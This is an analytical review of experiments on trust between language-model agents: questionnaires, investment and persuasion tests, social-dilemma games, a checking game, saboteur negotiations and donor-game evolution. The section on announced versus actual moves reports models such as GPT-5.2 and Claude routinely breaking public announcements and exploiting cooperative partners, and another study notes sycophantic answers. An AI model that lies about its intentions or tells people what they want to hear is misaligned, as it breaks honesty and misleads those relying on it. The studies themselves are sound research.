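| Model | Questionnaire | Investment, $10 stakes | Investment, $100,000 stakes | Changed its answer on contentious questions | Changed its answer about politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 79% | 71% | 36% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 58% | 33% | 78% | 61% |
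| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 75% | 75% | 60% | 32% |

GPT-4o and Gemini had the same questionnaire score, but Gemini invested far less and changed its answers at least twice as often. Either model could count as more trusting, depending on the measure.

Trust-building also affected the measures differently. After small talk, GPT-4o and Gemini scored much higher on the questions about faith, while DeepSeek's scores barely changed. Investments rose mainly for Gemini, and DeepSeek invested less at high stakes. Every trust-building method made the models significantly easier to persuade. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire answers mostly reflect sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell the other party what it wants to hear.

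To compare the measures, Buyl and colleagues ranked 24 versions of their methods by how much each raised each score. The rankings agreed closely for scores of the same type, such as investments at low and high stakes. Rank correlations between the questionnaire, investment and persuasion scores were low to highly negative. For example, small talk combined with a trusting system prompt raised persuasion the most and investment the least.

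No single measure of trust can therefore replace the others. A developer who used a questionnaire to check whether an agent trusts strangers too readily could miss that a few friendly messages make the agent much easier to persuade. Inferring trust from how often a model pays to check a teammate's work calls for the same caution.

The correlations are less solid than the number of versions suggests. They compare ways of building trust, not models, and the 24 versions fall into only four groups of closely related treatments. One system prompt also tells the model that it is "open to persuasion", so some of the persuasion effect is the model following that instruction. But small talk and the ready-made conversations also made the models easier to persuade, without any such instruction. The investment score mixes trust with generosity, because two of its 12 question templates give the partner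 no way to pay anything back. Since no partner returned or kept any money, the experiment can't show what happens to trust after a betrayal.

### Announced and actual moves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly observed betrayals in groups of five players over ten rounds. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, every player first wrote a private plan with its intended move and what it would announce. The players then made non-binding announcements one after another, and each chose its actual move in private. After seeing all the moves and payoffs, each player rated the others from 1 (certain to defect or lie) to 5 (reliably follows through).

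The table gives the share of moves that differed from the player's own announcement when all five players were the same model.

| Game | Main rule | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Five diners split the bill equally, whatever each orders | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | Going out pays only if at most two of the five go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
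| Tragedy of the commons | Each may catch up to 5 fish, but all get nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Unless someone volunteers, everyone loses 5 points | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | Each token contributed returns 0.3 to every player | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | Effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

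None of the models has a fixed level of honesty, since each one varies widely. GPT-5.2, for instance, ranges from 15% to 97%. Shi and colleagues write that a single model ranges from 0% to 98.6%, but 0% is Claude's figure and 98.6% is Llama's.

The private plan already differed from the announcement in about four fifths of these cases, as calculated from the published percentages. The prompt may have encouraged this by requesting the planned move and announcement separately and instructing the players to maximize their outcome. A similar instruction made several models defect in the experiments by Pal and colleagues. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the move.

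Players can break an announcement without trying to exploit anyone. In the diner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, while a player who alone orders the expensive dish earns 6.8. The GPT-5.2 players announced the cheap dish but almost always defected by ordering the expensive one, and earned 2 points each. The Llama players announced the expensive dish but almost always cooperated by ordering the cheap one, and averaged 2.99. Both groups broke their announcements at nearly identical rates.

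Honesty didn't guarantee cooperation. In the public goods game, Claude and GPT-5.2 each broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. The payoffs imply that Claude's average contribution rose from nothing to about two of its five tokens over the ten rounds. GPT-5.2's average peaked at one token in the second round and then fell almost to zero, so its players had learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute nothing.

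### Who gained in mixed groups

Shi and colleagues also placed one player among four copies of a different model. These are the results for the diner's dilemma when the lone player announced first.

| Lone player | Other four | Lone player's points per round | Others' points per round | Lone player's broken announcements | Others' broken announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 47% | 79% |
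| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 55% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 68% | 88% |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 55% | 85% |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 44% | 66% |

Llama lost out in all four of its pairings. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating an announcement as a commitment, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk, a message that binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs.

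The results for Claude don't fit this explanation well. Four Claude players took more from a lone Llama than four GPT-5.2 players did, yet the Claude players ordered what they had announced 86% of the time. Judging by the payoffs, they ordered the expensive dish in almost every round, while Llama ordered the cheap one in about half. So Llama lost mainly to players who had told it what they would do. Llama also ordered the cheap dish in groups of its own copies, after everyone had announced the expensive one. A simpler explanation is that Llama is more willing than the other two models to order the cheap dish, whatever the other players announce.

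Nobody punished the exploiters effectively, and the payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds. A diner can retaliate only by ordering the expensive dish, which raises the bill for everyone. Judging by the payoffs, the four Llama players facing a lone Claude still ordered the cheap dish more than 90% of the time, although each earned about a point less per round than in an all-Llama group.

One published result conflicts with this. When two Llama players were grouped with three GPT-5.2 players, the Llama players earned 4.38 points each and the GPT-5.2 players earned 1.53. For these scores to be right, GPT-5.2 would have had to order the cheap dish about 90% of the time, so the labels of the two groups may be swapped.

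A large payoff gap can also arise without exploitation. In the El Farol game, a lone Claude earned 7.40 points a round among four Llama players, who earned almost nothing. The Llama players usually announced they would go to the bar and then stayed home, which earns nothing whatever the others do. Claude's gain therefore reduced their payoffs very little.

### What the trust ratings add

The ratings mostly tracked how truthful the announcements were. In all-Claude groups, the average rating in the public goods game rose every round, from 1.00 in the first to 3.25 in the fourth and 4.19 in the tenth, as broken announcements became rare. In the diner's dilemma, Claude's ratings rose from 1.00 to 2.92, while GPT-5.2's stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2 and Llama's between 1.04 and 1.15.

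A player's rating is a poor guide to how well others treat it. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama players cooperated in nearly every round but gave each other some of the lowest ratings in the study. The Claude players defected in nearly every round but came to rate each other much higher, because they increasingly announced their moves in advance.

The mismatch was greatest when a lone Claude announced last among four Llama players. Claude earned 5.54 points a round and the Llama players earned 1.98, yet their average rating of Claude rose from 2.90 in the early rounds to 4.19 in the later ones. A high rating means that a player expects its partner to do what the partner announces, even if that is to defect, and Claude had kept 85% of its announcements. Claude rated the Llama players, whose cooperation it was profiting from, at only 1.15 early on and 1.71 later.

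An observer can work out how reliable each player was from the announcements and moves. The ratings show whether the players detected this, and they could also influence later play. Before each new plan, a player saw only its own ratings of the other players and short notes on them, not the full record of earlier rounds. It never saw anyone else's ratings, so one player's opinion of another could not spread to the rest. Shi and colleagues did not test whether a higher rating makes a player more cooperative, which would require changing the ratings independently of the record. Claude's ratings of its own copies rose in both the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, but its cooperation rose only in the public goods game.

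## Trust measured by what agents do with a teammate's record

A player who trusts a teammate can save the effort of checking the teammate's work. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) modeled this in repeated games, using strategies that check a partner only occasionally once it has cooperated often enough. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, applied the idea to language models, measuring trust by how much less a model spends on checking its teammates when it remembers their record.

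### A game in which checking costs a coin

Four agents, A to D, can escape only if one of them gives a correct four-part password. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent sees only its own puzzle. For the other three puzzles, it sees who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one living agent dies at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins, and the others score nothing.

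A, B and C are copies of the model being tested. D is a program that Chen scripts to answer correctly or incorrectly. Nobody tells the agents when D is wrong, so they have to infer it from a volunteer's death or from conflicting answers to D's puzzle.

The rules penalize delay. Suppose only one agent is willing to volunteer, and it doubts one part of the password. If that part is right with probability q, volunteering at once earns 4q coins on average. If the agent checks first, it has 3 coins but also a one-in-four chance of dying because nobody has volunteered, so it earns 2.25 on average. In this simplified case, checking first earns more only if q is below 56%.

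The models play a series of games and carry a summary of earlier games into each new one. Chen compares how they play with how the same models play without that summary. This comparison matters because the models differ greatly in how cautious they are when they have no record.

### How much checking falls with a reliable teammate

The table gives the average number of checks per game by A, B and C combined. The last column covers the ten games after D's only failure.

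| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four larger models gave up most of their checking, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini's result is unclear because its drop is marked as statistically significant in the paper's main table, but the appendix gives a confidence interval that includes zero. The model still checked twice as often after one failure as with a reliable D, which suggests that it takes the record into account.

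Most of the drop has little to do with D, though Chen interprets it as trust in a proven partner. Multiplying each model's number of checks by the share aimed at D's puzzle roughly separates the checks on D from the rest.

| Model | Checks of D: no memory | D always right | D wrong once | Checks of the others: no memory | D always right | D wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 3.68 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
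| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 4.05 | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 2.60 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 2.56 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.08 | 1.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.12 | 4.58 | 4.31 | 4.05 |

For the four larger models, checking D less often accounts for 4% to 29% of the drop. The rest comes from checking copies of the same model less often, and Chen never varied how reliable those copies were. Agents also learn from the summary how earlier games went, so a team may have settled into a routine. One Opus agent justified not checking by citing "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

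Comparing a reliable D with one that failed once is a better test of whether D's record matters, because the models have memory in both cases. Opus, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini checked more after the failure. Sonnet checked the same amount in both cases, although Chen writes that checking after a failure settles well above the level for a reliable teammate.

These averages come from five runs with the reliable D and ten with each pattern of failures. The reliable runs lasted until play settled, while the others lasted exactly 11 games, so the averages may weight early games differently.

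### Where suspicion falls after a failure

Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro single out the teammate that failed, while the two Claude models recheck the whole team. With memory of one early failure by teammate D, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini aimed 28%, up from 3%. The share stayed at about a quarter for both Claude models.

The contrast looks different when the baseline is a reliable D. Opus aimed only 12% of its checks at D in that case, so a single failure doubled D's share. After the failure, GPT-5.1 aimed roughly 66% of its extra checks at D, compared with 46% for Opus and 36% for Gemini. By this measure, Gemini spread its extra checks more widely than Opus did.

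Chen also varied when D failed. The table gives the share of checks aimed at D, averaged over the games in which D was right. The last column is not from the paper. It gives the average probability of failure, over the same games, that a player would assign to D if it noticed every failure and estimated the probability as (failures + 1)/(games played + 2).

| Games in which D failed | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Simple counter's estimate |
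|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% | 19% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 32% |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% | 42% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 59% | 45% | 51% |

Both Claude models concentrated their checks on D when it failed in the first two games, so their tendency to recheck everyone appears only after milder failures. They also checked D far more often after failures in games 1 and 2 than after failures in games 1 and 5, though the total number of checks was almost the same in the two cases (2.23 and 2.27 a game for Opus, 2.13 and 2.11 for Sonnet).

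Chen concludes that clustered failures cause more suspicion than spread-out ones, and that counting evidence alone can't explain this. The Opus results don't fully support either claim. Clustered failures in games 4 and 5 led Opus to direct fewer checks at D than spread-out failures in games 1 and 5. The simple counter also ranks all six patterns in the same order as Opus's shares, because its average depends on how early D fails. But Opus reacts more strongly than the counter to two failures at the start, and Sonnet's results don't follow the counter's order.

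The last three games allow a cleaner comparison because by then D has the same number of failures whether it failed in games 1 and 2 or in games 4 and 5, and the counter treats the two cases alike. Opus aimed 55% of its checks at D after the early failures and 39% after the later ones, as if three good opening games had earned D some credit. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a larger share at D after the later failures (92% versus 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% versus 21% for Gemini). Chen gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and with ten runs and few checks per game, they could easily change.

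### Which models scored best

Scores are the average number of coins each agent kept per game.

| Games in which D failed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 3.79 | 3.44 | 3.39 | 3.08 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 1.17 |
| 4 and 5 | 2.83 | 2.57 | 2.35 | 2.47 | 2.40 | 0.75 |
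| 1 and 5 | 2.92 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 1.03 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.87 | 1.92 | 2.38 | 2.68 | 2.71 | 0.69 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.60 | 2.01 | 2.09 | 2.35 | 2.55 | 0.93 |

GPT-5.1 came first and Gemini 2.5 Flash last in every scenario, but the order in between varied. Chen says that models that form trust earn more. However, GPT-5.4-mini, whose trust is in doubt, outscored both Claude models when D was reliable, and it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of the five scenarios with failures. (Chen also puts Sonnet fourth with a reliable D, but its score is the fifth highest.)

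Gemini 2.5 Flash lost coins to both checks and deaths. With a reliable D, each agent spent about 1.9 of its four coins on checks and would have kept 2.1 if everyone had escaped. Its agents kept only 0.86 each, so deaths cost them about 1.2 more. In the scenarios with failures, 99% of its agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered.

Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy. That holds where delay is dangerous, as it is by design in this game. If waiting had carried no penalty and one wrong password had killed the whole team, frequent checking might well have scored best.

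### When a check is worth its price

GPT-5.1's reduced rate of 0.42 checks a game could be too high or too low, and Chen does not calculate the best rate. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) calculate the best choices for 324 invented work scenarios with imperfect partners. Each scenario has three decisions, and the prompt gives the partners' behavior and the cost of each action, so the lowest-cost choice can be calculated exactly.

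In 74 of the scenarios, a model could begin by testing one of two partners, and in 32 of those no test was worth its price. Claude Sonnet 5 still bought a test in 29 of those 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced expected losses by only 0.046. Of the 108 unneeded tests the models bought, 61 could not have reduced later costs. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

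Models can respond to a partner's record and still choose badly. In one pair of scenarios, the cheapest choice was a basic contract after the partner had succeeded and a performance contract after it had failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after success and a guaranteed one after failure. They were right to become more cautious after failure, but they bought too much protection both times, which a measure based only on changes in behavior would miss.

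Telling models exactly how reliable a partner is didn't solve the problem either. Chu and Huang gave the models the correct probabilities in 24 of the scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight and made five new ones.

### Trust in competence and trust in intentions

Chen's D may be wrong, but Chen gains nothing if it is. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner is clearly able to cooperate but may choose not to. Research on trust distinguishes between whether a partner is able to do something and whether it is willing to. A 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, described in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (goodwill toward the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). *A closer look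 at how large language models trust humans* (2025) notes that the three can vary independently.

The escape game tests only trust in D's ability, since D can disappoint its teammates but has no motive to betray them. Many philosophers wouldn't call this trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, trusting someone means relying on both their competence and their willingness, and being open to betrayal. Annette Baier argued that a person who merely relies on someone can be disappointed but not betrayed.

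Chen's findings on recovery therefore can't be used to predict how the same models would treat a partner that exploited them on purpose, which the forgiveness rates in Affonso's games do measure. Research on people and robots gives a reason to expect a difference. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) cites earlier work in which failures of integrity reduced trust more than failures of competence did. Memory may also have a different effect when interests conflict. It reduced checking in Chen's game, but *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that some models cooperate less in social dilemmas as their record of past play grows longer.

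### Negotiating with a hidden saboteur

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) placed a saboteur among five negotiating agents. The agents negotiate a project with five open issues and four options for each. A deal passes if at least four of the five support it, and the talks fail if none passes within 15 rounds. Four agents are honest, and each has a private minimum score below which a deal is worse than no deal. The saboteur wants the talks to fail and tries to hide it. Every game has at least seven deals that all four honest agents could accept and pass without the saboteur's support.

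The same parties play 20 games in a row. After each game, every agent gives the others a trust score between 0 and 1. The negotiators carry only these scores into the next game, not the earlier transcripts. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of scoring: the model's own judgment, a rubric with five measures of obstruction, and a formula that turns the model's counts of good and bad conduct into a score.

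The analysis concentrates on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast because the other models either already agreed in nearly every game or often accepted deals below their own minimum. In the main setting, the saboteur had the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. But simply including the scores in the prompt never raised the agreement rate significantly above that of agents without scores.

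Sarker and colleagues then added guidance on how to use the scores. They told agents that an acceptable deal backed by high-scoring parties is probably close to the best available, and that waiting for a low-scoring party that keeps blocking may be worse than settling. They also told proposers to count the votes they could win and satisfy every party except one whose vote was already lost.

This guidance could help even without accurate scores, so two controls paired it with uninformative scores, either fixed at 0.5 for everyone or drawn at random. A third control gave agents with guidance the scores that agents without it had formed. Because the scores are the same, any gain must come from using them differently. The table gives Grok's agreement rates, with ranges covering the three scoring methods. "Hard bargainers" are honest parties instructed to hold out for a good deal.

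| What the agents received | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| No scores or guidance | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Guidance, all scores 0.5 | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Guidance, random scores | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| Real scores, no guidance | 41.0–46.5% | 35.5–45.0% |
| The same scores replayed, with guidance | 49.0–50.0% | 61.5–66.0% |
| Real scores formed and used with guidance | 50.5–53.5% | 58.0–68.5% |

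Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its scores, under any instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every instruction, so the replay gives only a minimum. With one hard bargainer, this minimum is 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method. With two, it is 3.5 to 8 points, and the confidence intervals include zero.

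The largest of these gaps, found with the formula-based scores, overstates the value of knowing whom to trust. Agents with these scores agreed in 35.5% of games without guidance and 66.0% with it. Agents with no scores agreed in 45.5%, so about 10 points of the gap only make up for the lower rate with unguided scores. Agents with guidance and random scores reached 55.5%, another 10 points higher, though that gain over having no scores could be chance. Only the remaining 10.5 points are the difference between real and random scores under the same guidance. The replayed scores compared more favorably with scores fixed at 0.5, doing significantly better in both settings, by 12.5 to 17 points.

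Guidance did not close the gap for Gemini. With one hard bargainer, it raised the agreement rate by at most 4 percentage points. With two, it did not raise the rate at all, although Gemini identified the saboteur in about 98% of assessments when it used its own judgment. In that setting, around 90% of its failed games with scores included a deal that every honest party could have accepted but that the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected.

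The role instructions probably explain part of this. They require hard bargainers to reject a merely acceptable deal by default, and to settle only on strong evidence that the others will offer no more. With the guidance, Grok's hard bargainers more often took the saboteur's constant blocking as such evidence. Gemini's hard bargainers ignored or set aside their trust scores in 74% to 94% of the votes that defeated a merely acceptable deal, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok's. The party casting the deciding rejection noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its vote was decisive.

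## Populations of agents with changing partners

The negotiators in the last experiment faced the same parties 20 times. In a large market, two agents may deal with each other only once, so neither can repay or punish the other. Cooperation then has to depend on indirect reciprocity, in which agents treat a partner according to how that partner has treated others.

### The donor game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donor game. In each round, the players form random pairs of a donor and a recipient. The donor decides how much to give up, and the recipient gets a multiple of it, often double. Suppose both players have 10 units and the donor gives up 5. The recipient gets 10, so the donor ends with 5 units and the recipient with 20. In the next round the roles switch, and the player with 20 units decides how much to give to somebody new.

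A donor who cares only about this round gives nothing. Suppose each gift takes 5 units from the donor and gives the recipient 10, the players alternate between the two roles, and everybody gives until someone refuses, after which nobody gives again. A donor who gives can expect −5 + 10δ − 5δ² + 10δ³ − … = (10δ − 5)/(1 − δ²), while a donor who refuses gets nothing from then on. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when δ is 0.5 or more.

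*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, in which δ must be at least the cost of a gift divided by its benefit. The paper treats δ as a discount on later payoffs, which has the same effect. The result requires that other players learn what each donor did. Never giving is the only equilibrium if only the recipient knows, however long the future, or if everybody knows which round is last. With public records and no known end, cooperation and never giving are both equilibria, so a population can settle into a high-trust or a low-trust state, just as a pair can.

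Ending all gifts after one refusal is a drastic punishment. A milder rule is to refuse only players who refused others, but *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains why this rule is fragile. Players who give to everyone earn just as much as those who follow the rule, so they can become common. A player who never gives can then profit from their gifts. The stable norms that theorists have found all allow justified refusal, in which a player who refuses someone with a bad record keeps its own good record. To apply such a norm, a donor must know both what the recipient did and to whom.

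### Twelve agents over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would arrive at such norms without instructions. Each population had 12 copies of one model. Each copy started with 10 units, and recipients received double what donors gave. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, then played 12 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Donors saw what share of its resources the recipient had given in the previous round, and to whom. They also saw what that player had given in the round before, and the same information one step further back.

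After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents received the survivors' strategies and scores as advice and modified those strategies to write their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

Vallinder and Hughes write that no two agents ever met twice. That can't be exactly right, because each of the 12 agents played 12 rounds in alternating roles and so had only six possible partners. The repeat meetings probably mattered little, because a donor's prompt contained no record of the donor's own earlier rounds.

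The main measure is the average amount agents hold at the end of a game. Because gifts are multiplied, this measure greatly magnifies differences in generosity. The table shows what the rules imply if every donor always gives the same share.

| Share of resources given | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became reliably richer over the generations. GPT-4o's populations became slightly poorer in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash's populations changed little overall, though several runs improved before cooperation collapsed. A randomly chosen Claude strategy from the first generation opened by giving 40%, and one from the tenth opened by giving 62%. The corresponding GPT-4o examples gave 20% and 6%.

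Three of Claude's five populations became cooperative and two failed. The successful ones began with average gifts of 50%, 53% and 54%, and the failed ones with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population will end in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Theory makes this plausible, but the evidence is weak, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failures would be the two runs with the lowest initial gifts one time in ten.

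Agents compete for survival with the other members of their own population, so one that gives less than the rest gets ahead unless others give it less in return. Selection therefore does not automatically favor generosity. Survivors had been more generous than discarded agents in six generations of Claude's best run and in two generations of GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes describe this effect as quite weak.

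The model itself may have contributed more. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This tendency would raise or lower a population's generosity even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes leave it to future work to test this by comparing the strategies that new agents write when the rest of the population stays fixed.

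In another version, donors could spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. With this option, Claude's average resources rose, GPT-4o's barely changed and Gemini's fell sharply. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, but Claude's did so in only 0.06%, or about four of the 7,200 encounters in five runs. Punishment this rare can hardly explain Claude's gain, which must come from the threat of punishment or from chance differences between runs. Those differences were large with or without the option.

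The pattern held when the multiplier was changed to 1.5 or 3. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude's agents and did not grow among Gemini's. This fits the theory that donors need to know whether a refusal was justified, although donors can also learn more from a longer record about how the population behaves in general.

All three models date from 2024, and their ranking should not be applied to their successors. Zúñiga Bolívar points out that OpenAI's model came last here, while a later OpenAI model was the most cooperative of four in an experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. That experiment used a different game and a different kind of selection, so it is not a replication.

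### Strategies that compete as programs

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that Zúñiga Bolívar extended. They had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 25 strategies for each of the same three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and ChatGPT-4o turned all of them into programs. Partners changed from match to match, but each match lasted 1,000 rounds, so direct reciprocity still worked within it.

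The strategies then competed in a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population:

1. Start with 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes.
2. Have every player play every other. For each match, a player draws one of the 25 programs with its attitude at random.
3. Choose one player to copy, with a chance proportional to its total points.
4. Have the copy replace a player chosen at random, whatever that player scored.
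5. Repeat from step 2 until all 12 players have the same attitude.

An attitude that has died out cannot return, and luck plays a large part in the outcome. With ChatGPT-4o's strategies and four players of each attitude, an aggressive player earns about 2.08 points a round under the published payoffs, and the others earn about 2.47 each. So the chance that the next player copied is aggressive is 30%, compared with 33% if the choice were purely random. Such a small disadvantage adds up only over many steps.

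The same payoffs produce two stable states, one aggressive and one cooperative. Against aggressive strategies, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earn 1.81 points a round and its cooperative ones earn 1.55. Against cooperative strategies, the aggressive ones earn 2.09 and the cooperative ones 3.00. When eight of the 12 players are aggressive, all three attitudes earn about 1.94, so selection at first favors none of them. Aggressive strategies took over in 66% of the runs that started with this mix, almost exactly their 67% starting share.

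Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times, and Zúñiga Bolívar ran each 500 times with four newer models. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive players. Each cell lists results for three prompts: a plain one, one in which the model criticized and revised its strategy, and one that disguised the game as a real-world situation. "Noise" means each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

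| Model that wrote the strategies | 4 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14, 19, 13 | 16, 28, 23 | 66, 49, 35 | 59, 63, 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4, 16, 14 | 15, 37, 17 | 36, 50, 41 | 41, 60, 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2, 23, 5 | 24, 29, 28 | 12, 59, 32 | 60, 62, 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, 21, 24 | 20, 36, 40 | 24, 56, 65 | 61, 73, 77 |
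| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14, 27, 19 | 31, 32, 36 | 36, 62, 60 | 63, 66, 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2, 4, 12 | 14, 25, 31 | 22, 28, 46 | 52, 60, 66 |

Without noise, the cooperative bias held. Aggression took over less often than its starting share of 33% or 67% in every case, old and new. With noise it held only partly. Among the newer models, aggression exceeded its starting share in three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt from a balanced start, and in another three from an aggressive majority. (Zúñiga Bolívar counts two in the latter group, overlooking Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70%.)

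Much of this bias would appear even if no model had written the programs. If the four aggressive players always defected and the other eight played tit-for-tat, the Moran process would end in defection about 1% of the time. That would rise to about 20% if eight of the 12 players always defected at the start. With the plain prompt, the figures were 2% and 22% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 2% and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Selection in long matches is enough to produce such results, as long as a model asked for a cooperative strategy writes one that retaliates.

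The models' behavior under a neutral instruction is better evidence of their own leanings. With the plain prompt, neutral strategies by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the two Gemini models cooperated with one another in at least 99.9% of rounds, while those by GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 88%. Willis and colleagues saw the same pattern in the older models and suggest that the models either cooperate by default or cannot tell a neutral attitude from a cooperative one.

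Noise makes tit-for-tat-like strategies retaliate by mistake. Willis and colleagues propose that noise helps aggressive players by making their attacks look like accidents, but a simpler explanation, that noise reduces what cooperators earn from each other, may account for most of the effect. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies played each other under the plain prompt, noise cut their earnings from nearly 3 points a round to about 2.1. This shrinks the advantage of cooperating, so the outcome depends more on chance and the starting shares. With noise, both older models' aggressive strategies earned less than the alternatives against every attitude, yet they still took over in up to 63% of runs when they began with 67% of the players.

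Comparisons between the two studies require some caution. Zúñiga Bolívar describes the protocol as identical but had each developer's own model write the programs, so differences in the models' coding skill may account for some of the change since 2025. Repeating the simulation 500 times also doesn't add to the 25 strategies sampled for each attitude and prompt.

### Larger and more anonymous groups

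In a two-player match, a player can retaliate against the opponent who exploited it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Their players meet in groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds and see only how many members cooperated in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games.

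In the public goods game, all contributions are doubled and shared equally among the group. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the common pool game, the players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. Each of 512 simulated users chooses a model and an attitude. After each generation, every user compares results with another user picked at random, and is more likely to copy that user's choice if that user earned more.

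The table shows the state of the population after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
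| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

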